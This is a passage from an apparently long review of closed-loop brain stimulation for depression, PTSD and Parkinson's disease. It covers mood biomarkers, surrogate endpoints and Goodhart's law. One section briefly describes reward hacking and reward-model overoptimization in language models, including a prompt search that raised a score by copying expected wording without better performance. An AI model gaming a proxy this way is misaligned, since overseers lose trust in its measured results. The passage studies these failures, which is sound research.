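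Faisal (2026), in *China's DeepAxtiv Brain Implant Reports 100% Response in Early Depression Trial*, writes that all six patients' scores on the Hamilton depression scale fell by more than half and that five fell to 7 or below. Jiang's article does not name a scale, and without a paper from the team, it is hard to confirm that they used the Hamilton.

### Theta rhythms, anxiety and trauma

A study from Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai gives some idea of how hard it is to find a signal that tracks mood. In *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers*, Linbin Wang and colleagues treated 26 patients with fixed stimulation, mainly of the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a small region that is similar in function to the amygdala and involved in fear and anxiety. At the last follow-up, after 19 months on average, 13 had responded, including nine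 who were in remission.

Patients with a weaker theta rhythm (slow activity at around 4 to 8 cycles a second) in this region before treatment tended to improve more. Among 17 patients, theta power explained 55 percent of the variation in how much their Hamilton scores had improved at three months. Measuring it could help doctors decide whom to operate on, but a closed-loop device needs a signal that changes with the patient's condition.

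To look for such a signal, the researchers took repeated five-minute recordings from ten patients during a crossover phase, with two weeks of active stimulation and two of sham. Theta power correlated moderately with Hamilton scores (0.42) and was lower after active stimulation than after sham. But the patients also rated how they felt at the time of each recording. Across 110 recordings, theta power correlated weakly with anxiety (0.24), accounting for about 6 percent of the variation, and did not correlate significantly with mood.

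A device that stimulated whenever theta rose would therefore target momentary anxiety, and only loosely. It might do nothing for a patient who was calm but took no pleasure in anything. Baseline theta did not predict improvement in anhedonia, the loss of interest and pleasure, either. Yet at six months, anhedonia was the only measured symptom whose improvement was associated with better quality of life, so a theta-driven device could miss the symptom most closely tied to these patients' quality of life at that point. This concern is weaker at one year, when improvements in depression and anxiety were also associated with better quality of life.

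The crossover had problems that will matter to other trials. Patients could tell whether the stimulation was on. In some patients who had active stimulation first, theta stayed low into the sham weeks, perhaps because the effect had not worn off. UCSF's 12-week periods should leave more time for that, but severely depressed patients can't be kept on sham treatment indefinitely.

In *A pilot study of closed-loop neuromodulation for treatment-resistant post-traumatic stress disorder*, Gill, Schneiders and colleagues (2023) did use theta activity to trigger stimulation, this time recording it from the amygdala in two men. Before treatment, theta power rose when the men looked at unpleasant photographs, when they listened to recordings of their own traumatic memories, and when their symptoms flared up at home. The researchers then programmed the implants to stimulate whenever low-frequency activity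 in the amygdala stayed high.

After 11 months, one man's symptom score had fallen by 88 percent and the other's by 37 percent. The second man's device had started on a stricter rule, stimulating only when activity was high on both sides of the brain at once. He got much less stimulation and improved little until the team relaxed the rule in the fourth month. Both men knew they were getting treatment, and the study had no control period.

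The second man's later results cast more doubt on the marker. Once he was getting more stimulation, his theta response to unpleasant photographs disappeared, and it was still absent at the last of the three test sessions. But his symptoms that month were not meaningfully better than before treatment. Anyone looking only at his amygdala would have thought the treatment was still working. This was a single session, and the photograph test is not quite the signal that triggered the device, but the two had moved together until then.

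Work on other conditions is at an earlier stage. Fleeting and colleagues describe a trial in OCD that maps each patient's brain with up to 15 temporary electrodes. The most helpful site differed among the first four patients, as did the markers of severe symptoms, although some features recurred. They also describe an experiment on decisions in which nine patients played a card game for stakes. The device gave one second of stimulation whenever theta power in the subthalamic nucleus rose about two standard deviations above its resting level. The patients made more risk-averse choices with this stimulation than without it.

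### What a mood marker measures

The most detailed evidence on how a mood marker behaves over months comes from the American trial of continuous stimulation mentioned above. Its experimental implants stimulated and recorded from the subcallosal cingulate, a region deep in the front of the brain. Psychiatrists set the voltage and sometimes raised it, as in any open-loop treatment. Alagapan and colleagues identified the marker afterwards, from six patients with usable recordings.

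Five of the six recovered in the typical way. The researchers labelled these patients' first four weeks of treatment "sick" and their last four, weeks 21 to 24, "stable response", and trained a neural network to tell the two apart from the recordings. When tested on a patient left out of the training, the network separated the two periods well, with an average AUC of 0.87. The researchers then used a second technique to condense what the network relied on into a single number, which is high when the patient is ill and low after recovery.

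The first and last weeks of treatment differ in more than mood. By the last weeks, the tissue around the electrodes has had five more months to heal, and the brain has had five more months of stimulation. A measure trained to distinguish the two periods could therefore partly track elapsed time. The researchers' best evidence against this is the data from the weeks in between and from the sixth patient, none of which they used for training.

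In the middle weeks, 5 to 20, the marker put patients in the same state as their Hamilton scores more than 90 percent of the time. This is impressive but easier to achieve than it sounds, because the study def。ines each patient as moving from "sick" to "stable response" once and never moving back. Over those 16 weeks, a marker that placed the change two weeks too early would still agree in 14 of them, or 88 percent. An error of that size hardly matters to a psychiatrist who sees a patient every few weeks, but it would make a device that adjusts itself daily act on the wrong state for two weeks. The marker also doesn't measure ups and downs within a day, which the study did not model.

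The sixth patient began the treatment phase with very low Hamilton scores and later relapsed. The marker crossed into the "sick" range at week 12, and the Hamilton score did so at week 17. This patient's marker moved in the opposite direction from everyone else's, so it can't have been tracking only the passage of time. A device acting on it could have raised the stimulation five weeks before anyone noticed a problem in the interviews, which is a long time in a severe depression. But the researchers found the warning by looking back at one patient. To know whether a device should act on such a warning, they would need to know how often the marker also rises in people who then stay well, because a device with too many false alarms would keep raising the voltage in healthy patients.

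Psychiatrists raised the voltage eight times across the patients studied. A week later, the marker had on average moved significantly towards recovery, but Hamilton scores had not changed consistently. The brain may change first and the symptoms follow, as the relapse would suggest. Eight changes may also have been too few to show up in a noisy score, or stimulation may act on the recorded signal more directly than on the illness. The data do not settle which explanation is right. A closed-loop device could not tell them apart either, because in all three cases it would raise the voltage, detect a fall in the marker within the week and record a success. In the patient who relapsed, the marker fell after an increase, but the improvement lasted only after the psychiatrists had raised the voltage three times.

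In one patient, the marker reached stable recovery at week 13, while the Hamilton score took until week 20. The researchers checked the score item by item and found that depressed mood had stayed constant, but increased anxiety was keeping the total high. The psychiatrist's notes describe fears about losing the depression and about "confronting feelings of loneliness and emptiness". Raising the voltage in this period lowered the marker but did not change the score.

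Alagapan and colleagues count it in the marker's favour that it separated depression from anxiety when the standard score did not. I think they are right. A psychiatrist who saw both numbers might have stopped raising the voltage and offered psychotherapy. But a device that ran on the marker alone would have made no further changes after week 13, and the patient would have been frightened and lonely for the next seven weeks with a reading in the normal range. A device that ran on the Hamilton score would have kept increasing a dose that was not helping.

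In all five typical patients, low beta power on the left side, one part of the signal, fell below its pre-treatment level in the first month of stimulation but had risen above it by weeks 21 to 24. Earlier studies, which recorded during surgery, also found that stimulation lowers beta power in this region. The immediate effect of stimulation was therefore the opposite of the change that accompanied lasting recovery.

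A simple threshold rule would go wrong here in either direction. Suppose the device stimulates more when beta is high, because recordings in the operating theatre showed that effective stimulation lowers it. This would seem to work for a month, but by the sixth month the patient is well, beta is above its old level, and the device increases the stimulation. Suppose instead that the engineer knows about this later rise and has the device stimulate more when beta is low. In the first week, stimulation lowers beta, so the device stimulates more, and if beta keeps falling, the device keeps increasing the stimulation until it reaches the cap. Either rule might be safe with a tight enough cap, but the cap, rather than beta, would then again be setting the dose.

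A device could avoid this problem by using the combined marker, which takes in many features at once, but the researchers had to pause the stimulation to get clean recordings. They think short pauses are harmless, and a device could schedule them. In the San Francisco case, the stimulation came in six-second bursts, with plenty of time between them for sensing.

Other evidence from the trial supports the marker as a measure of recovery. In videos of the weekly interviews, patients' facial movements changed at about the same week as the marker. This evidence is not fully independent, because the face classifiers were trained on the same early and late weeks. Patients whose brain scans before the operation showed more damage in the nerve fibres around the target also took longer to recover, as measured by the marker. These patients may need more time rather than a higher dose, but a device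 that treated slow progress as a sign of too low a dose would give them the most stimulation.

The two American teams found quite different markers. In San Francisco, high gamma power in one woman's amygdala indicated that she felt worse at that moment, and the device responded within seconds. The other team found that recovery in several patients over months was marked partly by a rise in gamma power in the right cingulate. High gamma power therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the region, the patient and the timescale.

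The timescale also affects what the device treats. The San Francisco team matched its marker to ratings of how the patient felt that day, which covered the whole range of her natural emotions. Such a marker may well respond to both a bad afternoon and the illness. Alagapan and colleagues wanted a signal that would not respond to bad afternoons, because people who have recovered from depression still sleep badly, worry and get upsetting news. They also propose using it differently, in a "clinician-in-the-loop" treatment where a psychiatrist considers the marker when deciding whether to change the settings.

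## Why correcting a marker can fail the person

Walking raised the beta reading of one patient with Parkinson's, so the implant stimulated more even though the disease had not changed. In the depression trial by Alagapan and colleagues, higher voltages shifted the marker within a week but had no consistent effect on symptom scores. Four quantities are enough to describe what can go wrong in cases like these: the condition the treatment targets, the marker that stands in for it, the system's response to the marker, and the person's welfare.

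A designer relies on the condition driving the marker, and on the marker setting the action through the control rule. The action is then supposed to improve the condition, which brings the marker back towards its target and improves the person's welfare. If nothing else affects the marker or the person's welfare, a corrected marker indicates that the person is better off. But the action may also change the marker directly, for example by altering electrical activity near the electrode without affecting the illness. It may change welfare directly, through side effects. Movement, sleep or an argument may also change the marker. The device receives only the marker, so it cannot distinguish between these causes of a change.

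Economists know a general version of this problem as Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms. In the regressional variant, choosing cases with a high score also selects cases in which the score is too high by chance. In the extremal variant, pursuing a high score leads to values at which the old relationship between the score and the goal no longer holds. The causal variant occurs when the controller's intervention breaks that relationship, and the adversarial variant occurs when someone else with different goals breaks it.

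| What goes wrong | Example | Closest variant |
|---|---|---|
| The action moves the marker but not the condition | A drug suppresses extra heartbeats, and more patients die | Causal |
| The marker is noisy and triggers at the wrong time | Walking raises the beta reading | Regressional |
| The link holds in the normal range and breaks at extremes | A dose high enough to abolish the marker does more harm than good | Extremal |
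| The marker is right on one time scale and wrong on another | Tumours shrink, but patients live no longer | None fits well |
| The person adapts to the action | The same dose does less each month | Causal |

The time-scale failure doesn't fit naturally into the scheme because Manheim and Garrabrant's simple models leave out time. The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own goals. It could arise if, say, an insurer offered a discount for a low heart rate and customers wore their watches only while resting.

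### When the marker improves and the patient does not

Drug researchers have long known treatments that correct a marker without helping patients. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that a trial uses in place of the outcome patients care about, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. Trials that use one can be smaller, shorter and cheaper. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, cite estimates that 20 to 78 percent of trials have a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the field and the definition. They also looked for a trial report that gave a good account of telling participants that the trial used a surrogate, but found none and had to adapt a passage from a trial protocol as an example.

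The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A surrogate should capture the whole relationship between the treatment and the true outcome. Let S(t) be the history of the surrogate up to time t, and Z the treatment a patient received. The criterion is then:

rate of the true outcome at t, given S(t) and Z = rate of the true outcome at t, given S(t) alone

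In other words, once a doctor knows how a patient's surrogate has behaved, learning which treatment the patient had should not improve the prediction of the outcome. *Informed decision‐making* lists two further conditions: the surrogate must predict the outcome, and any effect of treatment on the surrogate must lead to an effect on the outcome. Many markers predict the outcome but fail the other conditions. In *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, DeMets, Psaty and Fleming repeat the well-known warning that "a correlate does not a surrogate make".

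The best-known example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and doctors were giving hundreds of thousands of patients a year drugs to suppress them, hoping to prevent sudden death. The investigators first tried the drugs on each patient and randomized only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed, about three-quarters of the early recruits. Treatment had therefore corrected the marker in every participant before the comparison began.

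The investigators stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, early. After ten months on average, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, according to Journal Watch (1991).

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
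| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

This is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Most of the extra deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, and the investigators could not explain the increase. Prentice's criterion requires that patients with equally few extra beats have the same risk of death with or without the drug. The drugs must have affected survival in some way that the extra beats did not reflect.

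*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the trial's result from people who had recently had a heart attack to people with quite different heart conditions. This is a fair point, and it applies equally to encouraging results about a marker, which may hold only for the patients tested.

A similar warning comes from adaptive servo-ventilation, a mask treatment for pauses in breathing during sleep that adjusts its support to the sleeper's breathing. In SERVE-HF, a randomized trial in people with heart failure, cardiovascular mortality was higher with the treatment than without it. *Effects of Adaptive Servo-Ventilation on Nocturnal Ventricular Arrhythmia in Heart Failure Patients* notes that a German registry found no such increase. The randomized result deserves more weight because doctors choose which patients in a registry get the treatment, but the cause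 of the extra deaths is still uncertain.

The National Academies' *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) reproduces a diagram by Fleming and DeMets showing four causal reasons for such failures. First, the marker may lie outside the path by which the disease causes harm. For example, *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* reports that fluoride treatment made bones denser, but patients had more fractures. Second, the disease may cause harm through several paths, and the treatment may block only the one that runs through the marker. Third, the treatment may have harmful effects unrelated to the disease. Fourth, the treatment may help in a way that the marker does not reflect, in which case a closed-loop device keeps treating someone who is already well.

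Prentice's criterion suggests checking whether a patient with an implant is equally well in weeks with the same marker reading, whatever the voltage. If the patient is worse in the high-voltage weeks, the voltage is probably lowering the marker more than it relieves the illness. Psychiatrists tend to raise the voltage when patients are doing badly, so the comparison would be convincing only if researchers assigned the voltages at random.

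Passing the check would not prove the marker sound either. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as important in concept but "of limited usefulness in practice". *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that if a third factor affects both the surrogate and the outcome, the data can satisfy the criteria even though changing the surrogate does not improve the outcome. This can produce a "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

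A bad surrogate misleads the people who read a trial's result, but it does more damage in a loop, where the system uses it to choose its next action. A system with many actions to choose from may settle on whichever one moves the marker most easily. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a software case in which Wahi (2026) used an automated search to improve the instructions given to a language model that looks for defects. One change raised the score for the quality of the model's stated reasons from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by copying the expected wording, but the model became no more precise at finding defects.

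### How a fairly accurate marker produces mostly false alarms

Even a marker that follows the condition can trigger at the wrong time. The San Francisco classifier was right 77 percent of the time, but the share of its triggers that would be correct also depends on how often the patient is severely ill.

Suppose a patient is in a severe state 20 percent of the time. Let the marker's sensitivity (the share of severe moments it detects) and specificity (the share of other moments it does not flag) both be 0.77. A thousand checks would then turn out as follows.

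| | Severe state | Other states | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device stimulates | 154 | 184 | 338 |
| Device does not stimulate | 46 | 616 | 662 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Only 154 of the 338 triggers, or about 46 percent, are correct. The marker misclassifies the same proportion of severe moments and other moments, but the other moments are four times as common.

The share of triggers that are correct falls as the patient improves. If treatment cuts the severe state from 20 percent of the time to 5 percent, only about 15 percent of triggers are correct. Time in the severe state has fallen by three quarters, but the total number of triggers falls by only about a quarter, from 338 to 257 per thousand checks. A device with a fixed threshold therefore continues much of its stimulation after the patient has largely recovered.

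Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring more evidence. If the device waited for two positive readings in a row, and the errors in the two were unrelated, about 74 percent of triggers would be correct, but it would miss 41 percent of severe moments instead of 23 percent. Errors in successive readings are also usually related, because a patient who is walking during one reading is probably still walking during the next.

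Counting detections over a longer period may work better. In the San Francisco patient, Scangos and colleagues found that the number of detections in a ten-minute recording predicted her symptom state with 87 percent accuracy. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.87, 63 percent of the triggers in the illustration would be correct. But her device responded to single detections rather than the ten-minute count.

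The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does in response. The San Francisco patient could not feel her bursts of stimulation, and she recovered. But preliminary results from Fox's group suggest that stimulation can bring on depression in people who are not depressed. If so, a device that stimulates mostly at the wrong time might cause some of the illness it treats. A wellness app that keeps asking a contented user what is wrong could also lower that user's mood, though less severely.

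This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes as the easiest to beat, since a designer can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to discount a high score. The calculation above applies that rule. It implies that an implant's threshold should rise as the patient recovers, so someone has to keep checking how often the patient is still ill.

### When more correction does harm

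A marker may also be accurate in the range where researchers studied it and misleading outside it. The following illustration is deliberately simple. Let s be the strength of stimulation, and suppose that:

- marker = 10 − 2s
- welfare = 6s − s²

The term 6s is the benefit of treatment, and s² is the harm from side effects, which grows faster than the dose.

| Stimulation (s) | Marker | Welfare |
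|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |

A device that drives the marker to zero settles at s = 5, where welfare is 5. The best setting is s = 3, where welfare is 9 and the marker is still 4. At s = 5, the patient is only as well off as at s = 1, with five times the stimulation.

A cautious trial might miss the problem. If researchers tested only settings of 0, 1 and 2, they would see welfare rise each time the marker fell. A straight line through their three results would predict welfare of about 20 at a marker of zero, four times the true figure. The simple model fits the observed range well but fails beyond it, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency.

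In this example, either a cap on stimulation or a target of 4 instead of zero solves the problem. The cap need not be exact, since welfare is 8 at both s = 2 and s = 4. But nobody could find either number from the marker alone. The clinicians in ADAPT-PD had to examine their patients to set the equivalent limits.

AI researchers have measured the same rise and fall in language models, which developers often train to score well with a second model, the proxy, that predicts human approval. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" model in place of human judges and treated its score as the true one, so they could compare the proxy's score with it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarizes the result: the true score rises with the square root of the distance between the optimized model and the original, and then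 declines. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that strong optimization leads to kinds of outputs that were rare in the proxy's training data, and the proxy's score for these depends mostly on superficial features.

The true reward does not always decline as optimization increases. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf et al., 2025) identifies four possible patterns: the reward may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* adds that a proxy that is always too high by the same amount does no harm when a system uses it only to rank options, because the ranking stays the same. An implant, however, compares its reading with a fixed threshold, so a constant error matters unless the clinician set the threshold from readings with the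 same error. Even then, the threshold becomes wrong if the error drifts.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome of strong optimization depends on how common very large errors in the measure are.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the analysis to errors that are related to the goal. They define the proxy M as the goal G plus an error, and calculate the average of G when M is above a rising threshold. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, the average of G keeps increasing. If the goal has twice the variance of an unrelated error, G rises by about two-thirds of a point on average for each extra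 point of M. But in another example they construct, very large errors are fairly common and tend to occur when G is low, so the average of G falls towards its minimum as M rises.

Implant recordings probably resemble the second example more than the first, because movement and interference occasionally produce enormous errors. If measured beta power suddenly jumps to ten times its usual level, an artefact is more likely than a tenfold worsening of the disease. The device should then give the reading less weight, but a simple threshold rule responds with more stimulation.

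*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tests a remedy for the equivalent problem in language models that generate many candidate answers and keep the one with the highest score. Without the remedy, the quality of the chosen answer rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew, but it kept improving when the researchers lowered the scores of unusual answers. An implant could apply the same principle by returning to a fixed setting, chosen by a clinician, whenever a reading falls outside the range recorded during set-up.

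The most pessimistic result comes from *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026). They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that maximizes a fixed proxy does worse than one that acts without any information, unless the designer specifies what they want in an impractical amount of detail. They also prove that a limited amount of optimization can do better than none, which they call Goldilocks' law.

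Marklund and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. This is more pessimistic than reality, and they relax it only partly, by allowing groups of outcomes to share the same value. The result also depends on a huge range of possible outcomes. An implant that can only move one amplitude between two limits has little scope for this kind of catastrophe, but a system that can compose any message has far more. The same imperfect marker is therefore more dangerous in that system's control rule.

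### Slow effects and adaptation

Cancer trials show that a marker can be informative over months but unreliable over years. Patients whose tumours shrink tend to live longer, but shrinkage is an imperfect surrogate for survival. Across 24 trials of checkpoint inhibitors (drugs that help the immune system attack tumours), a drug's effect on shrinkage had a correlation of only 0.57 with its effect on survival. For the time before the cancer progressed, the correlation was 0.42. DeMets and colleagues attribute this mainly to longer-term effects that the early measurements miss, and suggest also recording how long each response lasts.

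Mood markers have the same problem, as the reversal of beta power in the cingulate showed. Tracking how long improvement lasts would help here too, because it would distinguish a patient who has six good months from one who has many good evenings. But even a measure averaged over several weeks could misclassify grief as illness.

Such reversals happen partly because the brain adapts. Alagapan and colleagues compare the beta reversal with the effect of common antidepressants, which at first suppress certain serotonin-producing nerve cells. The cells' activity returns over about two weeks. A device that used this activity as its marker would get different readings on day 3 and day 20, even at the same dose. This adaptation may be part of how the treatment works, so a device that counteracted it could delay recovery.

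Adaptation can also make the benefit fade. Scangos and colleagues note that patients often improve immediately when doctors first stimulate the ventral striatum, but that the improvement does not always last under continuous stimulation. They hypothesize that short, intermittent bursts can produce the immediate effect repeatedly. Their patient's recovery is consistent with this hypothesis but can't confirm it.

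Suppose a patient's brain adapts until each milliamp has half its original effect. A rule that holds the marker at its target will have doubled the dose by then, unless the cap has stopped it. The marker will have looked steady throughout, and only the record of doses will show the change. Anyone who supervises a closed-loop device therefore needs to check how much stimulation it delivers as well as whether the marker is in range.

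People also adapt by changing their habits. Someone who can rely on an app to calm them at bedtime may stop phoning a friend, and the app then has to replace the friend as well as treat the original worry. Manheim and Garrabrant's example of causal Goodhart is a wind farm that slows the wind its planners had based their predictions on. Similarly, the designer of a mood loop may measure how a user responds to help before the help has changed the user's habits.

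### When a marker beats self-report

A marker has to be judged against the other ways of finding out how a patient is, which are often poor. Bazarra Castro, Casitas and colleagues (2024), in *Biomarkers*, criticize the Hamilton and Montgomery–Åsberg scales as measures for DBS trials. Neither scale was designed for treatment-resistant depression or long-term follow-up. A recent stressful event can shift the score, and the total does not separate symptoms such as anhedonia. Bazarra Castro and colleagues suggest that some trials may have failed partly because of bad measurement rather than ineffective treatment.

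Blood pressure is a more reliable marker. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so a doctor can learn almost nothing about patients' risk of a stroke by asking how they feel. DeMets and colleagues accept blood pressure as a valid surrogate for drugs that lower it, based on many completed trials that measured patients' outcomes. They warn that this validity is specific to a class of drugs, and sometimes to a single drug. A depression marker that works for patients on medication would therefore need to be tested again in patients with implants, at the doses and over the periods for which the device will use it.

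The marker must also be free of the bias in the self-report. Scangos and colleagues matched their marker to the patient's own ratings. Such a marker can smooth out careless answers and provide readings when she is too busy or ill to fill in a form. But if a patient consistently played down her symptoms, a marker trained on her ratings would understate them too.

Alagapan and colleagues partly avoided this by training their marker only on weeks when patients were fairly clearly ill or well. The marker could then differ from the Hamilton score in useful ways, as it did for the patient with persistent anxiety. A marker can therefore improve on the measure used to build it if the training cases are clear.

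Bazarra Castro and colleagues describe four stages in establishing a marker for psychiatric DBS. Researchers identify something measurable that stimulation can change, test it within and between patients, link it to treatment response in clinical trials, and confirm its usefulness at several centres. The San Francisco marker comes from one patient and the cingulate marker from six, so most of this work remains to be done for both.

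## Changes in mood and behaviour caused by stimulation

The subthalamic nucleus, the usual target in Parkinson's disease, is only a few millimetres across. Surgeons aim for its upper outer part, which is involved in movement, but current can spread into the lower inner part, which belongs to circuits for emotion and reward. This can change how patients feel and behave even while their movement improves. Almost everything known about these effects comes from open-loop devices.

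### A filmed test of cause and effect

*Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes a 73-year-old man with Parkinson's disease whose only psychiatric history was one episode of hallucinations and hypersexuality brought on by his medication. Fifteen minutes after clinicians changed his stimulation settings to control a tremor, he became agitated and talkative, kicked out during a walking test and could not stop laughing. He denied feeling euphoric. Later, he grabbed a waitress in a restaurant. He described "doing things he wanted to do but also did not want to do".

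A local neurologist changed the settings and the behaviour stopped. Two weeks later the man returned to the clinic. Six hours after his morning medication, the team filmed him while changing the settings step by step. He rated his mood on a scale where a lower score means a better mood.

| Setting | Mood score | Excitement (0–10) | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 51 | 2–3 | Calm |
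| More current through a low contact on the right | 43 | 3–4 | Little change |
| Low contact on the left switched on as well | −4 | 5 | Ecstatic, pacing, grabs an examiner's leg |
| Current on the right reduced | −3 | 4 | No change |
| Usual settings again | 46 | 3 | Fairly calm |

This is good evidence that the left contact caused the change. Disease progression and life events do not come and go within an afternoon, and his two earlier episodes also involved that contact. But the paper mentions no blinding, and the team never tested the left side alone because the man was in distress. In an earlier report on the same patient, the clinicians blamed the right side.

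The man rated his mood highest at the stimulation setting under which he grabbed a member of staff. A device that adjusted stimulation to raise this rating would have picked that setting and kept it.

Switching a setting on and off works as a test only when the effect appears and disappears quickly. Suppose a patient starts gambling three months after surgery. By then the doctor has probably lowered the drug doses, the disease has progressed, and the patient may be going out alone for the first time in years. Turning off the stimulator for an afternoon would bring back the stiffness but reveal little about whether stimulation caused the gambling.

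### Mania, gambling and apathy in Parkinson's disease

Coutinho and colleagues cite a rate of 4 to 15 percent for elevated mood after subthalamic DBS. *Psychotic Symptoms Following Subthalamic DBS in Parkinson's Disease* describes a group of 82 patients, nine of whom (11 percent) developed elevated mood during or shortly after a change of settings. Many of these episodes are too short or too mild to be diagnosed as mania or hypomania.

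Experiments have reproduced parts of this state. According to the *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*, Valerie Voon's group found that high-frequency stimulation through the lower contacts made Parkinson's patients more willing to take risks. But in the card game described by Fleeting and colleagues, short bursts triggered by theta activity in the same nucleus made patients more cautious. Whether stimulation increases or decreases risk-taking may therefore depend on where and when the pulses arrive.

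Impulse control disorders, such as compulsive gambling, shopping or sexual behaviour, are a known side effect of dopamine drugs. DBS can cause these disorders too, but it can also relieve them because it lets doctors reduce the drugs. The German guideline *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium* describes a prospective study of 217 patients, 23 of whom had such a disorder before surgery. A year later, 22 of the 23 had recovered completely, but eight of the other 194 patients had developed a disorder, so the total fell from 23 to nine.

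Lower drug doses probably account for most of the improvement in impulse control disorders after surgery. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* cites a 12-month comparison that found no significant long-term difference in severity between operated and unoperated patients. Scores fell soon after surgery, largely because patients took less medication. The review attributes new cases to misplaced electrodes or to doctors reducing the drugs too little.

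Stimulation also directly affects decisions. *Subthalamic control of impulsive actions* reports that it can worsen patients' choices by shortening how long they deliberate, yet clinical studies consistently find fewer impulse control disorders after surgery. Acting too fast and being unable to resist a reward may be separate problems. *In Parkinson's disease dopaminergic medication and deep brain stimulation* describes tests of 20 patients with their drugs and stimulators on and off. With both on, patients made more hasty responses, but they did not become quicker to draw conclusions from limited evidence or more inclined to take a small reward now over a larger one later.

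Apathy, a loss of motivation, is harder to attribute to stimulation. *A multicenter double-blind randomized crossover study* puts its prevalence after subthalamic DBS at 21 to 78 percent. But *Feasibility and acceptability of high-intensity interval training for apathy* reports that about 40 percent of people with Parkinson's have apathy anyway, so a rate measured only after surgery is weak evidence of the surgery's effect. Studies also use different scales, which *Effects of deep brain stimulation on non-motor symptoms in Parkinson's disease* (2026) identifies as a general problem in research on the non-motor effects of DBS.

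Comparisons within the same patients are more informative. *Treatment of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease and Implications for Underlying Pathophysiology* cites a meta-analysis in which apathy scores rose after surgery, regardless of how much doctors had reduced the drugs. The planners of the crossover trial still think drug reduction probably contributes. Their trial will compare stimulation of the upper part of the nucleus with standard care in the same patients, which should help show how much the effect depends on the site of stimulation.

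Low mood may be a more common problem than elation. Lellis, Menacho Herbas and da Silva (2024), in *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, reviewed 11 studies and found that depression was the most frequent psychiatric disorder after surgery. Some of this depression may come from changes in medication. Diao, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Premature drug reduction after subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation*, compared matched patients and linked worse depression to reducing medication too early.

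Depression after surgery is also the clearest warning sign for suicide. *A multicentre study on suicide outcomes following subthalamic stimulation for Parkinson's disease* links it to both attempted and completed suicide. Attempts were also associated with being single and with a history of impulse control disorders or compulsive medication use. These associations can help doctors decide whom to watch closely, but they do not show that stimulation causes suicide.

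Comparing operated and unoperated patients is also difficult because the two groups tend to differ from the start. The groups in *Suicide in Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, each with more than 11,000 people, had nearly identical rates of past suicidal thoughts (2.4 and 2.5 percent), but different rates of past bipolar disorder (1.7 and 4.4 percent) and depression (25.4 and 20.4 percent).

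### Hypomania when stimulation reaches reward circuits

Changes in mood are much less surprising when stimulation is used for OCD or depression, because surgeons often choose targets in or near the brain's reward circuitry, such as the nucleus accumbens and the ventral part of the internal capsule, a bundle of nerve fibres beside it. The meta-analysis *Predictors of deep brain stimulation response in patients with obsessive compulsive disorder* found side effects of stimulation in 26 studies, most commonly transient hypomania. *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* also describes these episodes as usually transient and sometimes reversible by adjusting the stimulation settings.

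The few available studies give mixed evidence on whether people with bipolar disorder are especially vulnerable to mood changes caused by stimulation. *Long‐Term Efficacy and Resting‐State Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Changes* cites a study of stimulation in the ventral internal capsule in which four of five bipolar patients had temporary hypomanic episodes. Adjusting the stimulation and medication ended the episodes. The patients' scores on a standard mania scale did not change significantly, so reporting only average scores on that scale could have hidden the episodes.

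*Neuromodulation Strategies in Lifelong Bipolar Disorder* cites a 24-week trial in which seven patients with bipolar II disorder received stimulation in the subcallosal cingulate instead, and none became hypomanic. The site may be safer, but seven patients are too few to establish this. Even if stimulation there made one patient in five hypomanic, there would be about a 21 percent chance of seeing no cases among seven patients.

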